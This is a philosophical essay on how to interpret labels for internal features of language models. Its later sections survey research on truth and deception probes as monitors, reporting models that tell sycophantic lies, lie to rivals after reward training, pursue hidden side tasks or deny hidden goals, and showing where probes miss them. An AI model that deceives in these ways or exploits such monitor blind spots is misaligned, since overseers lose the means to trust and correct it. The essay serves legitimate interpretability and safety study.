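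But people choose the answers they think are accurate. If the raters share a mistaken belief, the process rewards the mistake, and one could say that the states' function is to track what raters believe. A defender could reply that raters often check claims, so accuracy explains much of the pattern in their choices. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is also simplified and imaginary, and the feedback applies to whole answers. To show that a particular latent had gained a function, a researcher would need evidence that post-training kept or strengthened it because of what it tracks.

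They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. A model that has to predict very varied text can save space by representing the situation behind the text. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on move records from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its activations that marked each square as holding the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or no piece. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

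This is a favourable case, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece. Text from 1750 doesn't determine whether water is H₂O or XYZ. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have fixed rules that ordinary text lacks. Because of this second argument, the revised version of their paper also no longer fits neatly in the row for chatbots only.

#### Identical models with different histories

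Functions depend on history, so Coelho Mollo and Millière have to address models with the same weights but different histories. They adapt the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of lightning in a swamp creating a perfect copy of a man. They say that a model whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model would not refer to anything until it had some learning history. They add that if a model reached a chatbot's exact weights by luck through pre-training alone, its states would refer only where pre-training had given them a function.

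Søgaard regards such results as absurd. He imagines a language model so good at dialogue that fine-tuning it into a chatbot changes none of its weights. Only the chatbot would then refer, although its weights are identical to the original's. If people uploaded copies of both, only some of these identical files would understand language.

The result is odd, but externalists already accept something like it. The two "water" models of 1750 are also identical but differ in what they refer to, so identical weights alone can't refute a theory of this kind. The objection would also apply to Søgaard's own position wherever it relies on external causes. A better objection to the chatbots-only view is that ordinary language models seem to meet Butlin's conditions for sharing people's concepts. One of these is deferring to experts, and Søgaard points out that the people who wrote the training text can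 count as experts.

Jumbly Grindrod (2024) raises a different worry, that a marginal procedure like fine-tuning can't make the difference between a system with meaning and one without. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that fine-tuning doesn't have to explain why models are impressive, since simple organisms have states that represent things and an impressive system might have none.

#### What function does for the three claims

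Like Williams's account, this one makes the world-independent claim false. It also makes the no-instances claim harder to defend. No unicorn has left a trace in any text, so training can't have selected a latent for carrying information about unicorns. A defender would have to derive a unicorn latent's content from states for horses and horns, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière say that complex representations get part of their meaning from basic ones.

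The finer-than-extension claim faces a similar difficulty. If every animal with a heart has a kidney, a state that carries information about one carries information about the other, and selection may not favour either description. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is misguided for a scientific theory to worry about exactly which content a state has. That may be reasonable for edge detectors, but someone who wants to label one latent "heart" and another "kidney" can't ignore the worry.

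### What the designers intended

Wheeler denies that models join chains of communication, but he thinks their outputs can still be true or false. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends a message to "Samuel", the purposes of the people who set up the system are enough to make the name refer to one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of him. Wheeler also gives the example of a thermostat that displays the temperature. It has no intentions, but its designers built it to state truths, and it does so when it works properly.

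He argues that a language model's designers likewise built it to give true and relevant answers, and succeeded. An identical model that came about by accident would produce the same text without saying anything true. Wheeler adds that a model treats names somewhat as Quine proposed treating them in a scientific language, by replacing them with descriptions. If so, an intensional reading of a name latent, such as "the Italian mathematician who gave axioms for arithmetic", would be true but incomplete.

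A thermostat's engineers connect a particular sensor to a particular display, but no one at an AI company connected the name "Peano" to the mathematician, and most of the company's engineers may never have heard of him. They could intend the model to use every word as the writers of its training text used it, but this is close to Koch's claim that the design secures continuity. Wheeler grants that the outputs' meaning depends on people having written the training text on purpose, so he and Koch disagree mostly about how the meaning gets from the text to the output.

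This route also helps an interpretability researcher less than it helps someone who reads the model's answers. The designers may have intended the answers to be true, but they didn't design the latents, which training produced and a sparse autoencoder later picked out. The designers' purposes could make the outputs refer even if the internal states that produced them stood for nothing in particular.

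### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all of these routes. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces it with certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

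The example is a problem for the view that a history of use is enough. "Bat" has one history of use for the animal and another for the equipment, so a model that inherited both would need something to select between them when it writes the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker sometimes defers to another speaker. If Sita overheard the sentence without knowing which bat it concerned, she could report it and mean whatever the first speaker meant. They think such cases are rare, and note that even Kripke required an intention to defer.

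They do not require the intention to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she implicitly intends to talk about the animal if the animal concept leads her to say "bat". Researchers could look for this in a model. Suppose one latent is active when a model writes about bats in caves and another when it writes about cricket, and swapping them changes what the model goes on to say about the bat. The model would then have two states that select between the two uses, as Sita's concepts do.

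Hattiangadi and Schoubye's observation about the starting vector for "bat" doesn't rule out such states. They also point out that a model chooses its words partly at random, and that its possible answers may contradict one another, whereas the answers Sita chooses among all express the same belief. But the randomness comes from how engineers sample from the model's probabilities, and they can turn it off.

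Even if the two states were found, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the states separate two patterns of text, and that neither is about an animal. They say that if models have implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical relations between tokens. Whether the "cave" latent is an intention to speak of animals depends on whether it represents animals, which is the question the argument was supposed to answer.

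They also reject conceptual role as a substitute for intentions, because the same pattern of relations can fit different meanings, as in their electronic gate example. If they are right, an intensional reading of a label such as "the animal bat" is false. A label such as "text in which 'bat' occurs near 'cave'" might still be true, but it describes strings, not animals. They accept that people can learn truths from a model's outputs even if the outputs mean nothing.

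### Testing Søgaard's sixth position

Søgaard proposes that models have both inferential and referential semantics, and that reference comes from internal causes for some concepts and external causes for others. He gives colours as an example of concepts whose reference a model can fix through its internal structure, while chains of communication more naturally fix the reference of proper names.

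His evidence for the internal half is that researchers can align models with one another, or with representations of images, without being told which items correspond. They can also extract a bilingual dictionary from two models trained on different languages. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential relations.

It isn't clear why a researcher couldn't align two sets of words by their similar inferential relations alone, even if the words had different meanings, as in English and English*. Søgaard anticipates part of this objection by separating weak reference, a relation to some representation of the world, from strong reference, a relation to the world itself. He claims only that the evidence supports weak reference. But a match between two sets of vectors doesn't establish what either set is about, so weak reference alone would add little to an intensional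 reading.

He also replies to Newman's theorem, which implies that some set of things always has the same structure as the model. In his view, a match is not trivial because the distance measure inside a model is fixed and people can interpret the relations. But fixing the measure inside the model doesn't fix which relation outside the model corresponds to it. And if people have to interpret the relations first, the structure alone doesn't determine what the representations refer to.

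Søgaard argues that if external causes alone were enough for understanding language, almost any model would qualify, including one that had memorised its training text or learned only that capital letters follow full stops. He also imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the ..." with "door", one because it links "slam" with "door" and the other because it links "Benny" with "door". Both have the same causal connection to the sentence, but the first seems to understand it better.

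These cases count against externalism as a theory of understanding, but not clearly as a theory of reference. Lucy refers to Peano even though she understands almost nothing about him, and Koch claims only that models refer in the same way. Søgaard also observes that a network's final weights depend on its random starting weights as well as on external causes. An externalist can agree, because externalism is about what a state refers to, not how training produced it.

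The sixth position has the advantage of allowing different explanations for different words, but it doesn't settle what happens when the explanations disagree. Suppose a model's state for "teal" occupies the place in its colour structure that best matches what people call turquoise. If structure fixes the reference, the model is using an unusual word for turquoise, but if the community fixes it, the model means teal and is wrong about the colour. Søgaard assigns colours to structure, so on that view the model would be right about the colour even though everyone else would say it was wrong.

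Patel and Pavlick's experiment is also awkward for him, because GPT-3's internal relations did little to select the real colours over rotated ones.

A more defensible version would have both causes contribute to the meaning of the same word, in different ways. Relations inside the model would determine how it presents something, and the model's history would determine what that thing is, much as Field combined conceptual role with reference. The intensional reading would then be true but incomplete for "teal" and "philosophy". For "Barack Obama", and for "water" if Putnam was right, the stated role would be only part of the meaning and would not determine the rest.

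Experiments on the model alone could not confirm this version, because conflicting theories of reference can be consistent with the same activations and answers. If the model has learned one false sentence about an obscure footballer, its word for him refers to him according to a theory based on chains of communication, but probably doesn't according to a theory based on structure.

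## Deciding which uses the reading supports

Researchers can use a label before philosophers agree on a theory of reference, because some uses depend on extension much less than others. Steering a model with a latent requires only that the latent affect the model's output. Finding the same concept in another model requires that the two representations play a similar role. Monitoring requires that the latent be active in the right actual cases. Attributing a belief or a goal requires conditions under which the belief would be true or the goal satisfied.

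### Steering

A researcher can use the "unicorn" direction to make a model write about unicorns without knowing whether the direction refers to anything. The label is then a prediction about the output, and the researcher can check it by reading the output.

A label that comes from a probe or from activating text describes when a direction is active, so it doesn't support a prediction about what steering with that direction will do. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones in several domains. Steering with directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while a direction that detected truth in every domain slightly reduced that relative confidence.

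Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced a model's MLP blocks with sparse units that approximate them. For each prompt, they traced which units contributed to a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity and which contributed to the model's choice of next token. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the units that contributed only to the toxicity score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those that contributed only to the next token changed the token for every prompt and lowered the toxicity score by 0.7.

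They conclude that encoding a concept and generating a token depend on separate mechanisms. One of their examples is a harassment report that quotes an abusive message. A model may represent the message as toxic and still continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed".

The separation is only partial. Switching off the units that appeared in both traces lowered the toxicity score by 66.0, more than switching off the probe-only units did, and changed the next token for 38% of prompts. The results for truthfulness were weaker. In Gemma, removing the probe-only units changed the next token for 25% of prompts, and in Llama 3.2 1B it left the probe's score almost unchanged. Both models are small, and the next token is a narrow measure of what a model writes. The researchers also selected the token units for their effect on that token, so removing them would be expected to change it.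 Still, someone who finds a direction with a probe should test separately whether it can steer the model.

### Finding the same concept in another model

A researcher who says that two models share a concept can also leave open what the concept refers to. The two "water" latents of 1750 have the same role even if one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, so a comparison of roles would match them. But the researcher has to say which relations belong to the role, because measures of structural match give different results depending on which relations they count.

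Ying and colleagues found a case where this choice matters by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that developers made by training them further. They built a set of sycophantic lies, in which a model changed its first answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could detect these lies.

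AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The reported AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. If a truth representation's role includes its relation to sycophantic answers, then further training changed the concept. If not, the base and chat models may have the same concept, but a lie detector carried over from the base model would still work less well in the chat model.

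### Monitoring

Imagine a latent labelled "deception" that is active in 90% of deceptive cases and 1% of other cases. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that one case in 1,000 is deceptive. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08

Of 100,000 cases, 100 would be deceptive, and the latent would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 999 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged cases, or about 8%, would be deceptive.

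These three rates are facts about when the latent is active and how often models deceive people, so nobody could work out any of them from the meaning of "deception". If one case in ten were deceptive, the same latent with the same label would be right in about 91% of its alarms.

The label also doesn't specify which cases the latent should cover. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model can be sycophantic without using, or even having, the concept of sycophancy. The same is true of deception. A monitor needs a latent that is active when the model deceives, whether or not the model uses the concept of deception. A latent for the concept should also be active when the model reads a spy novel, although it isn't deceiving anyone.

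Researchers usually report an AUROC for such monitors, which can hide how few cases they catch when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If 18.9% replaced the 90% in the invented example, about 2% of alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the benchmark counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a long run has many turns in which a false alarm could occur.

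The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from a Gemini model. It therefore detected signs of falsification in the transcripts and couldn't have been reading the state of the model that wrote them.

### How truth and deception probes fail on new cases

The oldest failure of this kind involved negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did not work on negated versions of the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the result depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, so the probes ranked true negated sentences below false ones. In the middle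 layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

An early probe may have been tracking something like whether the city and the country belong together. In sentences without "not", they belong together exactly when the sentence is true, so the training data fit this property and truth equally well. Poulis and colleagues say only that early probes may capture surface features. They also found that truth became detectable later in the model for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and that probes generalised much less well to statements that took several steps to check.

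In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. One fictional truth was that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, so a researcher who labels such a direction "true" should say whether the label covers sentences about people who don't exist. The probes failed almost entirely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which meant that true statements went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

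Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe's training data can leave its label open. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials alone, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are the same in every example. The probe could be tracking either. On rival trials the two are always opposites, so for any probe trained in this way

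AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial he tested. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The information was still there, because probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who took the first probe to measure truth might conclude from it alone that the model had learned to hide the truth. The jointly trained probes had about twice as many examples, including correctly labeled lies, which a real monitor may not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so these probes may have been reading a copy of the input.

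In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes for the true bit were both 100% accurate on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Checking the probes only on new examples from the same source, as is usual, would not have revealed this difference.

Broader training data can make probes more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when the data changed. Training on text in a variety of styles raised their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are less optimistic about a general detector. A single probe for every kind of deception improved performance by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind afterwards improved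 it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations build probes for the specific kinds of deception they are worried about.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of tests, where some of the agents were secretly pursuing a second task, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. In another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. There they used a more specific question about hidden side tasks, because the general one caused false alarms in long runs. Writing the specific question required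 some idea of what the agent might be doing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. Nobody could have told the denials apart by reading them. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, though, only about 3% of the flagged denials would be lies.

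### Attributing a belief or a goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes are false. Such a statement may be true, if the model is mistaken, so the researchers need to know what the model believes rather than what is the case. They count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- the context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model used;
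- the model asserts it once they remove a pressure or incentive to deny it;
- the model could not have done well in its training without learning it.

The researchers use these three conditions to decide what the model believes, without reading the belief from its activations, and then train the probe on those judgments. The probe's success shows that activations differ between the two kinds of case, but its label "believes" comes from the three conditions.

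A researcher who says that a model believes something must also say what would make the belief true, though not whether it is true. The belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, for example, is true only if a certain bridge is large, so the researcher has to say which bridge. Similarly, a researcher who says that a model has a goal must say what would count as achieving it, though not whether it has been achieved.

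#### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to take up this harder task, which he calls propositional interpretability. The aim is to explain a system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or being 80% confident that something is the case. His main challenge to researchers is to build a thought logger, which would record a system's important attitudes over time. In a simple chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

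A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the proposition doesn't show the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents lenders as often turning down members of some group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

Chalmers finds that existing tools only partly meet the challenge. Researchers have edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so that it recommended flying there to see it. But the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called ...". Probes can decode propositions, but a researcher has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts, but they mostly don't show how the concepts combine. Some models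 write out their reasoning in sentences, but this text can misdescribe how they reached an answer.

The programme assumes that a state's content comes from information (what the state correlates with, now or during training) and use (what the state goes on to do in the system), both of which researchers already study. Chalmers thinks information explains perception well but not concepts such as addition or democracy, and that use often leaves several contents possible. He therefore expects a good theory to include both, but says nobody has a complete one.

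Chalmers accepts that Twin Earth is a problem for the programme. A thought logger could take facts about the environment as input, or it could record only narrow content, which the twins share. He thinks that in practice researchers can usually write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" without losing much explanatory power.

That substitution is reasonable for water, because a model and its twin would behave alike. It works less well for goals about particular people. An agent with the goal of protecting Ana and an agent with the goal of protecting the company's chief executive behave alike while Ana has the job, but differ once she resigns. If a log described the first agent's goal as protecting the chief executive, a reader would wrongly predict its behaviour after she resigned.

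Chalmers counts a thermostat as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming for 70, and calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. He does not require the system to have a mind, which avoids a dispute about minds. But the thermostat's representation is correct only if the temperature is 60 degrees, so the attribution still needs truth conditions.

#### Objections to the programme

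In the unfinished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts that anyone has shown that networks contain propositions. A probe that recovers the state of an Othello board may be combining information about squares and colours that the network itself never combines. Interventions show that the network uses this information, but not that it combines it into a single representation.

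The best evidence for propositions comes from Feng and colleagues, who in 2024 used binding identifiers to decode statements such as "Bob lives in Peru." Tsvetkov objects that the vectors for Bob and Peru remain separate and only share a tag, which she calls associative binding. She argues that a proposition requires structural binding, which would produce one representation with Bob, Peru and the relation of living in a place as its parts.

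A proposition may not have to take this form. The words of a written sentence are also separate marks, and their arrangement is enough for them to express a proposition. If swapping the tags makes a model answer as though Alice lived in Peru, the tagged vectors do much of what a proposition does. But Tsvetkov also points out that nothing in the scheme represents the relation, so a tag alone can't distinguish living in Peru from having been born there.

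Even if networks do contain propositions, she argues, a researcher may be unable to map states to attitudes. Networks use overlapping directions, so one activation may partly align with directions for believing that Alice admires Bob, wanting to visit Peru, and many other attitudes. One attitude may also be spread over many directions. Researchers first described refusal as a single direction, but later work found a cone of directions. Attributing an attitude is more ambiguous than labeling a concept, because the researcher must also determine which proposition is involved and whether the model believes it or wants it.

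Her remaining objection is that there may be too many attitudes to manage. As Chalmers notes, a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only active or significant attitudes. Tsvetkov replies that inactive attitudes can matter too, as when stereotypes stored in a model's weights affect its answers, and that an attitude with a small effect may influence others. Networks may avoid the problem by taking shortcuts and ignoring most of what follows from their beliefs. One model gave correct directions around Manhattan, although the street map researchers reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets. But researchers would then have to determine which consequences each model ignores.

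This seems her weakest objection, because people's beliefs have endless consequences too, and we explain what people do by mentioning the few that are relevant. Her point about mapping is harder to answer. A log is useful only if its entries are the right ones, and the failures of truth probes show how easily a researcher can mistake one property for another that coincides with it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise argue that methods for mapping internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. Under the approach they criticise, a state counts as an attitude only if it carries information, can affect behaviour, has content that can be true or false, and plays a certain role in the system. They observe that researchers using this approach rely heavily on mechanistic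 interpretability to find such states.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which Levinstein wrote with Simon Goldstein, is more favourable to internal representations. It argues that, according to several leading theories, the activations of language models probably refer to things and have truth conditions. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and the paper finds the evidence for these inconclusive. A researcher could accept its argument about a representation's content and still have no grounds for saying that the model believes that content.

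### A form for reporting a label

A label alone doesn't show which of these uses it can support. Researchers could make this clear by reporting four things with each label. The table gives these for two invented latents.

| Entry | "Unicorn", for steering | "Deception", for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intension claimed | Conceptual role: its connections to latents for horses, horns and myths | A function from possible inputs to activity, in Carnap's sense |
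| Evidence | Text that activates it; the effect of adding and removing its direction | Its activity on transcripts that people had sorted into deceptive and honest |
| Tests passed | Steering worked on new prompts; swapping it with "gryphon" changed answers about horns, and swapping "gryphon" with "griffin" changed nothing | Active in 90% of deceptive and 1% of honest transcripts from a new source |
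| Left open about extension | Whether anything outside the model helps to fix the content | How often deception occurs in use; whether sycophantic lies activate it; whether the model believes that its statements are false |

The entry on intension should name one account, because "It represents the concept of deception" could be a claim about a role, a procedure or a pattern of activity, and each needs different evidence. The entry on tests should include failures and the rival labels each test ruled out, so that a reader can see whether "true" was tested against "what the prompt asks for". If the reading is based on a name such as "Barack Obama", the last entry should give the referent or state that the label covers only information associated with the name.

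A new use requires new entries. If an engineer used the "unicorn" latent to find every story about unicorns in a library, the steering tests would not show how many stories it missed.
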